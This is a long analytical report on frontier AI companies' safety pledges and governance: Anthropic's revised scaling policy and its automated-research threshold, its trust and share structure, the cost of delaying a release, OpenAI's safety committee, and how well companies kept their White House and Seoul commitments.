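| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
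| Its close competitors are all careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their protection, with delays if needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is much better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

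The appendix contains no promise for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, a situation the 2023 promise covered. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, because the careless competitor would carry on. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so without that evidence the company is free to go ahead.

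### Goals and risk reports

In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic grades its own progress towards them.

Some of the goals are easy to check because they set a deadline and a measure of success. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It would judge success by comparing the two sets of findings in a report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. But Anthropic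 judged the result itself, and it describes the bounties as covering its biological weapons filters, so a careful reader would ask whether the chemical filters were tested too.

Other goals use verbs that are easier to satisfy, such as "launch." By April Anthropic had met its goal of launching the security research projects, and it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a new policy framework on the pace of AI development. Readers can check whether the company meets that date, but a company can publish such a framework without slowing down.

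The other new document is the risk report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe its models' dangerous abilities and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks much of the argument into numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the argument could be wrong. An outside expert can dispute these claims more easily than a general assurance.

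Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risks, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. So if the company carries on in a close race, readers should at least learn that it considers the risk high.

Since a revision in July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in the public version of the report. The same revision cut the group of employees entitled to the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

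### Whether the old promise was worth more

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by describing problems with the old policy. The thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the US government's focus had shifted to competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's intent.

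It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Critics mostly objected to the loss of the firm promise. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered safety commitments from any AI developer worthless. If Anthropic couldn't make such a promise, it was hard to see why another company would.

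In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The post argued that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Readers had still easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

The defence is stronger for the later versions than for the first. From October 2024 the policy let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The 2023 text had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have counted, and the footnote about other companies' models also weighed against the defence.

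*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, narrowly sided with Anthropic. It argued that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. But it raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

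The conditional pledge is more useful to a reader who wants to predict what Anthropic will do, because a promise that a company would break under pressure is misleading. The old promise was probably a better restraint on the company, because outsiders could have pointed to a broken promise if Anthropic had carried on without the required safeguards in 2025. Under the conditional pledge, Anthropic can do so in a close race without breaking a promise.

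Anthropic's account is evidence that firm requirements can work. The company says its old policy led it to develop better filters against weapons questions, because it needed them to comply with level 3. It hopes that non-binding goals will have the same effect, but it hasn't yet shown that they will when a goal is expensive and a competitor is about to release a better model.

### How the wording of a trigger mattered

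Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and the threshold for automated AI research changed twice. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that this meant progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers. For example, if those abilities normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means they grow 81-fold in one year instead of two. Version 3.1 also allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met if it were to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

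In July Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach. The pace now also had to be double the fastest Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. The earlier wording required only that a continuation of the trend "could" bring even greater acceleration, but now this had to seem "likely". Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI and had been hard to put into words.

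The exact wording soon mattered. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, a week after the new wording took effect, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the private report, read the public evidence as showing that they had.

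On November 10 Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The words "or expect" let the company decide before its measurements were conclusive. The announcement also weakens any suspicion that Anthropic tightened the definition in July to avoid ever having to say it had met the threshold.

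It is less clear what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. The company's plan for this threshold includes keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development, but it does not include a pause. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though the company called this conclusion uncertain. So on a literal reading, Anthropic has met the threshold but may not yet have a model that triggers the review. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

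The news was in the prospectus, but Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only the safety documents could easily have missed it.

### Two other texts

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

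The promise of testing names the actors and the action but doesn't make clear when testing is required. A signatory could decide that outside testing wasn't appropriate for any of its models and still say it had kept its word. Without a deadline, it could also put off the decision. The promise to share alerts is somewhat better, because others may hear about an incident, but a company could still dispute whether it was serious. The Seoul commitments require more, even though they let each company set its own thresholds.

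OpenAI's condition on competitors works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". By using "may", OpenAI allows itself to make the change but doesn't commit to making it. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

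OpenAI decides whether most of these conditions hold, and the clause has no deadline or penalty. Outsiders can check only the public acknowledgement with any confidence, and only if they find out that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards.

The two companies' clauses differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. OpenAI's requirements then stay in force, because OpenAI needs evidence of a careless competitor before it can relax them. Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply, because it depends on evidence that Anthropic is ahead or that its competitors are careful. A reader who finds a condition about competitors should therefore check whether the pledge still applies when that evidence is missing.

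### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose a company offers a buyer this sentence: "We are committed to working with independent experts to test our most capable models where appropriate." The lazy company could invite a professor to lunch. A checkable version, with invented numbers that the two sides could negotiate, might read:

> From March 1, 2027, we will not release a model that outscores our previous best on the tests listed in the annex until an outside tester has had the finished model for 20 working days. The tester will have no financial interest in our company and will decide whether the access was sufficient. Within 30 days of release, the tester will publish its findings, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. If we release a model without this testing, we will tell every customer within five working days, and any customer may cancel without penalty. We will publish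 any change to this pledge 90 days before it takes effect, and no change will apply to a model already in testing.

This version answers all seven questions, and a customer could check most of it from the release date and the tester's report. The company's lawyers would probably object first to letting the tester decide whether its access was sufficient, since that could delay a launch. A customer who concedes this point should at least ask that the tester's published findings state whether the access was sufficient.

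The rewritten pledge still lets the company release a model that the tester found dangerous. To prevent that, the buyer would need one more sentence, in which the company agrees not to release a model with a listed dangerous ability until the tester confirms that the safeguards against that ability work.

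## Who can enforce a pledge inside the company, and with what money

Few AI companies give an outside tester the power to block a release. The people who can hold back a dangerous model usually work for the company or sit on its board, and they must do so while customers wait and bills fall due. Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should ask who could make an AI company miss its revenue target. To answer that, they need to know who decides on releases, who can overrule or replace those people, and whether the company has enough money to delay a release.

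Anthropic is the easiest company to examine, because it filed its charter, its trust agreement and its accounts when it sold shares.

### Who can sue over the public benefit

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can get into legal trouble for putting the public ahead of shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, where Elon Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests, so shareholders would have a weak case against Anthropic's board if it turned down a profitable launch.

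This legal form is much harder to use against a board that launches a model too soon. Anthropic's prospectus describes balancing interests as a legal requirement. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the same law as giving the board "legal latitude", which is closer to how a court would apply it. Under Delaware law, directors meet the balancing duty if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision and didn't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. A board that read worrying test results and released the model anyway would probably meet this standard.

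Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so about 22,500 shares would be enough. Many pension funds could meet that threshold. The people a model might hurt can't sue unless they own shares, even though the duty exists partly for their sake.

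### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
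| F (a single share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders control those seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. The founders keep this power even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split the way the Class A votes do. The share disappears once their joint company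 has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Big investors have even less say than the public. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters.

The trust's four seats make a majority. Its trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth position was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's first filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

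If the trust picks a director for the "designated" seat, one of its four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, the president and co-founder, sits on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally expects independent directors there but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

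Readers of the filing disagree about how strong the trust is. Sharma calls its right to elect a board majority "substantial institutional power", while Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The designated seat makes Mowshowitz's view plausible. Without that seat, the trust and the founders can each count on three directors, so neither side is sure of a majority unless the employees support it. But the founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's other three directors, so they face more resistance than most founders who control a company.

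Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, explained that a supermajority of shareholders served as a check on the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. Critics worried that a few large investors might reach it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, pointed out that nobody could assess this check without knowing the thresholds. Another forum post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026), appeared shortly before the public filing. It found no shareholder override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic has since filed the agreement. An investor who wants to rely on the trust should read the clause on amendments first.

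### A dispute over a launch

Suppose Anthropic has told customers it will release a new model in March. In February its testers find that the model is better at planning cyberattacks than they expected, and they ask for another 90 days. The chief executive wants to launch on time and watch users more closely.

The testers can't stop the launch themselves. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk report is adequate and what to do with the model. Sharma's account doesn't cover what happens if the two disagree.

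The board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, and withholding this approval is one way it could do so. But the rule doesn't apply if the chief executive argues instead that Anthropic's own safeguards are good enough. Because management writes the argument, it has some influence over whether anyone else gets a veto.

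The board can still step in, because under Delaware law it directs the company's business and can replace the chief executive. It also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But someone would have to tell the directors about the dispute and get them to vote in time. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on a release.

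If the founders' three directors want to launch, the result depends on the trust's directors:

| The trust's directors | Vote on the delay | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four want the delay | 4 to 3 | Delay |
| One of the four sides with management | 3 to 4 | Launch |
| One seat is empty and the other three want the delay | 3 to 3 | Depends on the rule for ties |

The case in the last row is plausible. According to loops, one of the trust's four seats was empty in October, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force at the time. If the current charter has the same rule, a single vacancy could decide the dispute in favour of the launch, so both the rule and the vacancy are worth checking.

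If the board votes to launch, the trust could replace the directors it elected, but it would have to do so before March. It has more influence earlier, when it decides whether to appoint directors who would vote for an expensive delay.

Even a board that wins the vote may not get its way. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to fire him were leaving. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a safety concern, but the episode is still the best evidence of what can happen when a board opposes both a popular chief executive and the staff. Anthropic's employees would also have a formal vote if the dispute turned into a fight over the designated seat.

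### Who can go to court over the trust

If the trustees never met, or approved a risk report without reading it, an outside shareholder would need at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" to ask a court to enforce the trust agreement. The shareholder must have held that much for at least a year and keep it until the lawsuit ends. Several investors can pool their holdings to reach 10%. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

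By a rough estimate, that threshold is at most about 1.1 billion shares, worth almost $100 billion. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, so the company has about 17 billion shares in total. Amazon, Google and the fund own about a third of them, all without general votes. That leaves at most about 11 billion voting shares, and the threshold is a tenth of those. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares in the whole offering, so an investor would have had to buy nearly all of it and then wait until November 2027. To sue over the public benefit, an investor needs only $2 million in shares.

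The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can each enforce the agreement without meeting the threshold. So in practice, an outsider who suspects that the trust is inactive depends on the trustees, management or the founders to go to court.

### OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has explicit power to require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures, including a halt to a release, even when a model meets the company's own thresholds. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which the foundation controls and owns 26% of. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirmed that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.

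The Delaware attorney general set similar conditions at the same time. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. This rule is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must balance competing interests and can count lost revenue as a reason to launch.

Day-to-day decisions look much the same at the two companies. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a deputy then decides whether to release it. The committee has to notice a problem and intervene.

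Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026 and can attend meetings of the commercial board without voting. Having directors who serve only on the foundation's board helps, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about the committee, so outsiders can't observe how it works.

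The two attorneys general are the outsiders who can enforce these undertakings. If OpenAI abolished the committee, or let the business choose its own directors, either could go to court. They would have a much weaker case if the committee examined a dangerous model and approved it, because the undertakings give the committee a power but don't require it to use it in any particular case. Customers and users can complain to the attorneys general but can't enforce the undertakings themselves.

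OpenAI's arrangement has one clear advantage over Anthropic's, which is that a public official can defend it without buying any shares. Anthropic's trust has a different advantage because it is separate from the board it elects. An investor choosing between the two on governance alone should ask each company for an example of the committee or the trust changing a decision.

None of the main safety promises in Zhipu's prospectus gives a person or a committee the power to hold back a model. A ministry considering Zhipu should ask who has that power and whether the chief executive can overrule them.

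### Budgets, staff and computing

A safety team needs people and computing power to find out whether a release should be delayed. Investors will rarely find figures for either in a prospectus. American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to report safety spending separately. A new rule for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, will require companies to break down their expenses further, but by type, such as pay and depreciation, rather than by purpose.

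Companies' plans for the money they raise are just as broad. Anthropic intends to use its proceeds for general corporate purposes, including computing and infrastructure. In its prospectus, Zhipu allotted about 70% of its proceeds, or HK$2.9 billion, to research on general-purpose models. It planned to spend 10% each on its model platform, on partnerships and investments, and on working capital. Some of the research money may pay for safety work, but Zhipu hasn't committed to spending any particular amount on it.

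A company that does publish a safety figure can choose its own definition, so a reader should ask what the figure includes:

| Figure | What it could show | How a company could inflate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | Whether safety work grows with the business | Counting content moderation, ordinary computer security or work on reliability |
| Staff | Whether anyone has time to test the models | Counting researchers who spend an afternoon a week on safety |
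| Computing | Whether safety research gets a resource that every other team wants | Counting tests of whether the product works |

Computing power is probably the most informative of the three. A company can hire safety researchers without slowing anything else down, but it can't use the chips it gives them to train or sell a model. But the promise has to be checkable afterwards, as OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power to a safety team shows.

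Totals can also mislead when a company is growing fast. Suppose a developer's annual spending on computing rises from $5 billion to $20 billion, while the part spent on safety rises from $250 million to $500 million. The developer can truthfully announce that it has doubled its investment in safety, although safety's share of computing spending has fallen from 5% to 2.5%.

An investor can learn little about a safety team's authority from its size, even if the company reports that size honestly. Ten people who can delay a launch may protect the public better than 200 who can only write papers. An investor should therefore ask whether the head of safety can go to the board without the chief executive's permission, and whom he or she reports to.

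### What a 90-day delay would cost

Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, a board should ask its chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay. An outsider can roughly model such a delay for Anthropic using published figures.

Anthropic had $16.956 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That quarter had 92 days, so revenue averaged about $184 million a day, or $16.6 billion over 90 days.

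A delay would cost much less than that, because the existing models would stay on sale. The company would lose only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. If revenue over the next 90 days would be 45% higher with the new model, which is close to Anthropic's latest quarterly growth, the company would earn $24.1 billion with it.

| What happens during the delay | Revenue | Loss from the delay |
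| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth falls by half | $20.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Growth stops | $16.6 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Growth stops and existing customers spend 10% less | $14.9 billion | $9.1 billion |
| All sales stop | Nothing | $24.1 billion |

The second or third row seems most realistic if a rival releases a better model in the meantime. Some customers would wait, so some of the money would be delayed, not lost. But a customer who moves to a rival may stay there for years, which the table leaves out.

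About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, most of them for computing, fall due in the 12 months after September 30, according to Zinner. That is about $17.4 billion every 90 days. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it delays a model, but a delay reduces the revenue that would help to pay it. The company also has no operating profit to absorb the lost revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a $974 million profit in the second.

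Anthropic has enough cash to easily survive the delay in the imagined dispute, so its management could not credibly tell the board that the delay was unaffordable. Mowshowitz put the company's funds at $131 billion before the offering, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together that is $248 billion, less whatever it has spent since. Operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, so at that rate, 90 days without any sales would use up about 7% of its cash.

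The pressure to launch comes from future payments. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, and EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. Together they equal more than 15 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can pay only if it keeps growing quickly, so repeated delays would threaten its ability to pay much more than a single delay would. Some of its suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights to pressure the company.

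Shareholders might lose far more from a delay than the company would. Reuters, in a report carried by KSL, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. If news of a delay cut the share price by 5%, the shares would lose about $75 billion in value, ten times the revenue lost if growth stopped. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and would lose about $1 billion on paper, though they have pledged to give most of that away. Employees who own shares would lose money too, and not all of them have made that pledge.

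The same calculation gives a different result for Zhipu, which took in 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025. Even 90 days without any sales would have cost it only about 95 million yuan, or $13 million. But it had a net loss of about $325 million in those six months, some of which may be accounting charges. At that rate it would lose about $160 million in 90 days whether or not it launched anything, more than a quarter of the roughly $557 million it raised in Hong Kong. A company in that position needs good news for its investors, usually a new model, more than it needs the sales.

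OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't do this calculation from audited accounts. A large customer or investor can still ask the company for its own estimate, and ask whether executives' bonuses depend on revenue or launch dates. Anthropic's annual disclosures on executive pay should help to answer the question about bonuses there. If the people who decide on a release would lose their bonuses by delaying it, the board has given them a financial reason to launch, which no safety policy mentions.

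## Whether AI companies have kept earlier pledges

Outsiders can't watch a board decide whether to delay a launch, but they can look up what the company did with its earlier promises.

To check whether a company kept a pledge, a reader first needs the pledge's original wording. Companies edit their web pages, so an archived copy is safer than the current one. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The reader should then decide what would count as keeping the pledge before looking at what the company did, to avoid accepting whatever turns up. The next step is to find what was promised, note its date, and read the company's explanation if it is late or missing. Often nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept its word, and in those cases the pledge shouldn't be counted as either kept or broken.

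xAI's record shows why old copies matter. Early in 2025, the company published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In August it published the final framework, without those thresholds. A reader who opened only the final version would never know that Grok 4 had crossed a line. xAI could fairly say that a draft isn't a promise, but the sequence is still worth knowing before trusting its next threshold.

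### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025, is the most complete check of a single set of pledges. It covers all 16 companies that signed. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. For each company and indicator, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to December 31, 2024, and didn't count leaks or press reports. They gave one point if they found enough evidence and none if they didn't.

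Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. That agreement isn't very high for yes-or-no questions, since random answers would match about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices. The guidance may have helped them, or companies that already had large safety teams may have been more likely to join.

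Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two of three possible points, and no company got all three. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences to thieves. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own, so the promise never suited them well. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points, so companies can evidently say something useful without giving much away.

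The scoring was also generous in places, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The study can't show whether signing changed any company's behaviour.

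An enterprise buyer can look up where its supplier scored zero and ask to see the missing evidence under a confidentiality agreement, so it may learn more than the researchers did.

### Who published the framework promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check. About a month after the deadline, METR listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, counting xAI's draft. In December 2025, METR still listed only the same 12 companies.

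Publishing something is only part of the promise, since the frameworks were also meant to contain thresholds and a commitment to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of these elements each framework contains, and sorting the signatories by that record gives a less flattering picture:

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| Framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
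| Framework that lacks at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks from frontier models | IBM, Samsung |
| No published framework | 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

So six of the 20 had published the core of what they promised, though a stricter reader might count fewer. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories in February 2025 and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. The ten included Meta, even though it had published a framework, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

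Some of the six have also retreated. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. That is a fair description of the pause pledges, but it fits the safety frameworks less well, because California and the European Union now require large developers to have one.

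### Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai

None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published a framework by early December 2026, though the last firm evidence is from around the middle of the year. The evidence is clearest for Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, because the company reported this itself. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute sent out in April 2026, Zhipu chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" as the status of its framework. That was more than a year after the deadline and a few months after it had promoted its Seoul signature to investors.

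*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in June 2026, reports that none of the three companies, including MiniMax and 01.ai, had published a frontier safety policy. MiniMax and 01.ai could at first say that they had joined the pledge only days before the deadline, but too much time has passed for that to excuse them.

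Zhipu's other survey answers are more reassuring, if they are accurate. It says it can withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and has tested this in the past year. It also reports an emergency drill, a written response plan with a round-the-clock duty roster, and points of contact in government. It says it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but hasn't published it because the field is moving fast and much remains uncertain. That reason is weak, because twelve companies faced the same uncertainties and published anyway, and the Seoul text allows signatories to revise their approach.

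Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the institute's Index signed it. So Zhang may well be sincere about the danger, and Zhipu may be doing some of the work, but the company hasn't kept the one promise it made in Seoul that anyone could check.

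This kind of silence is common in China. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. But a company that publishes nothing may still have done safety work. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. Companies also can't claim that they lack a template, because Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a model framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can trigger restrictions on development or release.

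Chinese developers can reasonably reply that their government already regulates them. Providers of public-facing models must register them and pass a security assessment before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that such rules gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. But the security assessments mostly cover content, discrimination and individual rights, and cover the threats in the Seoul text much less. Reviewers for the 2026 edition of the index called it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

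Five of the eight signatories without a full framework are from outside China. One of them, the French developer Mistral, has signed the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework, so Mistral may have an unpublished one.

### How two organisations rate the companies

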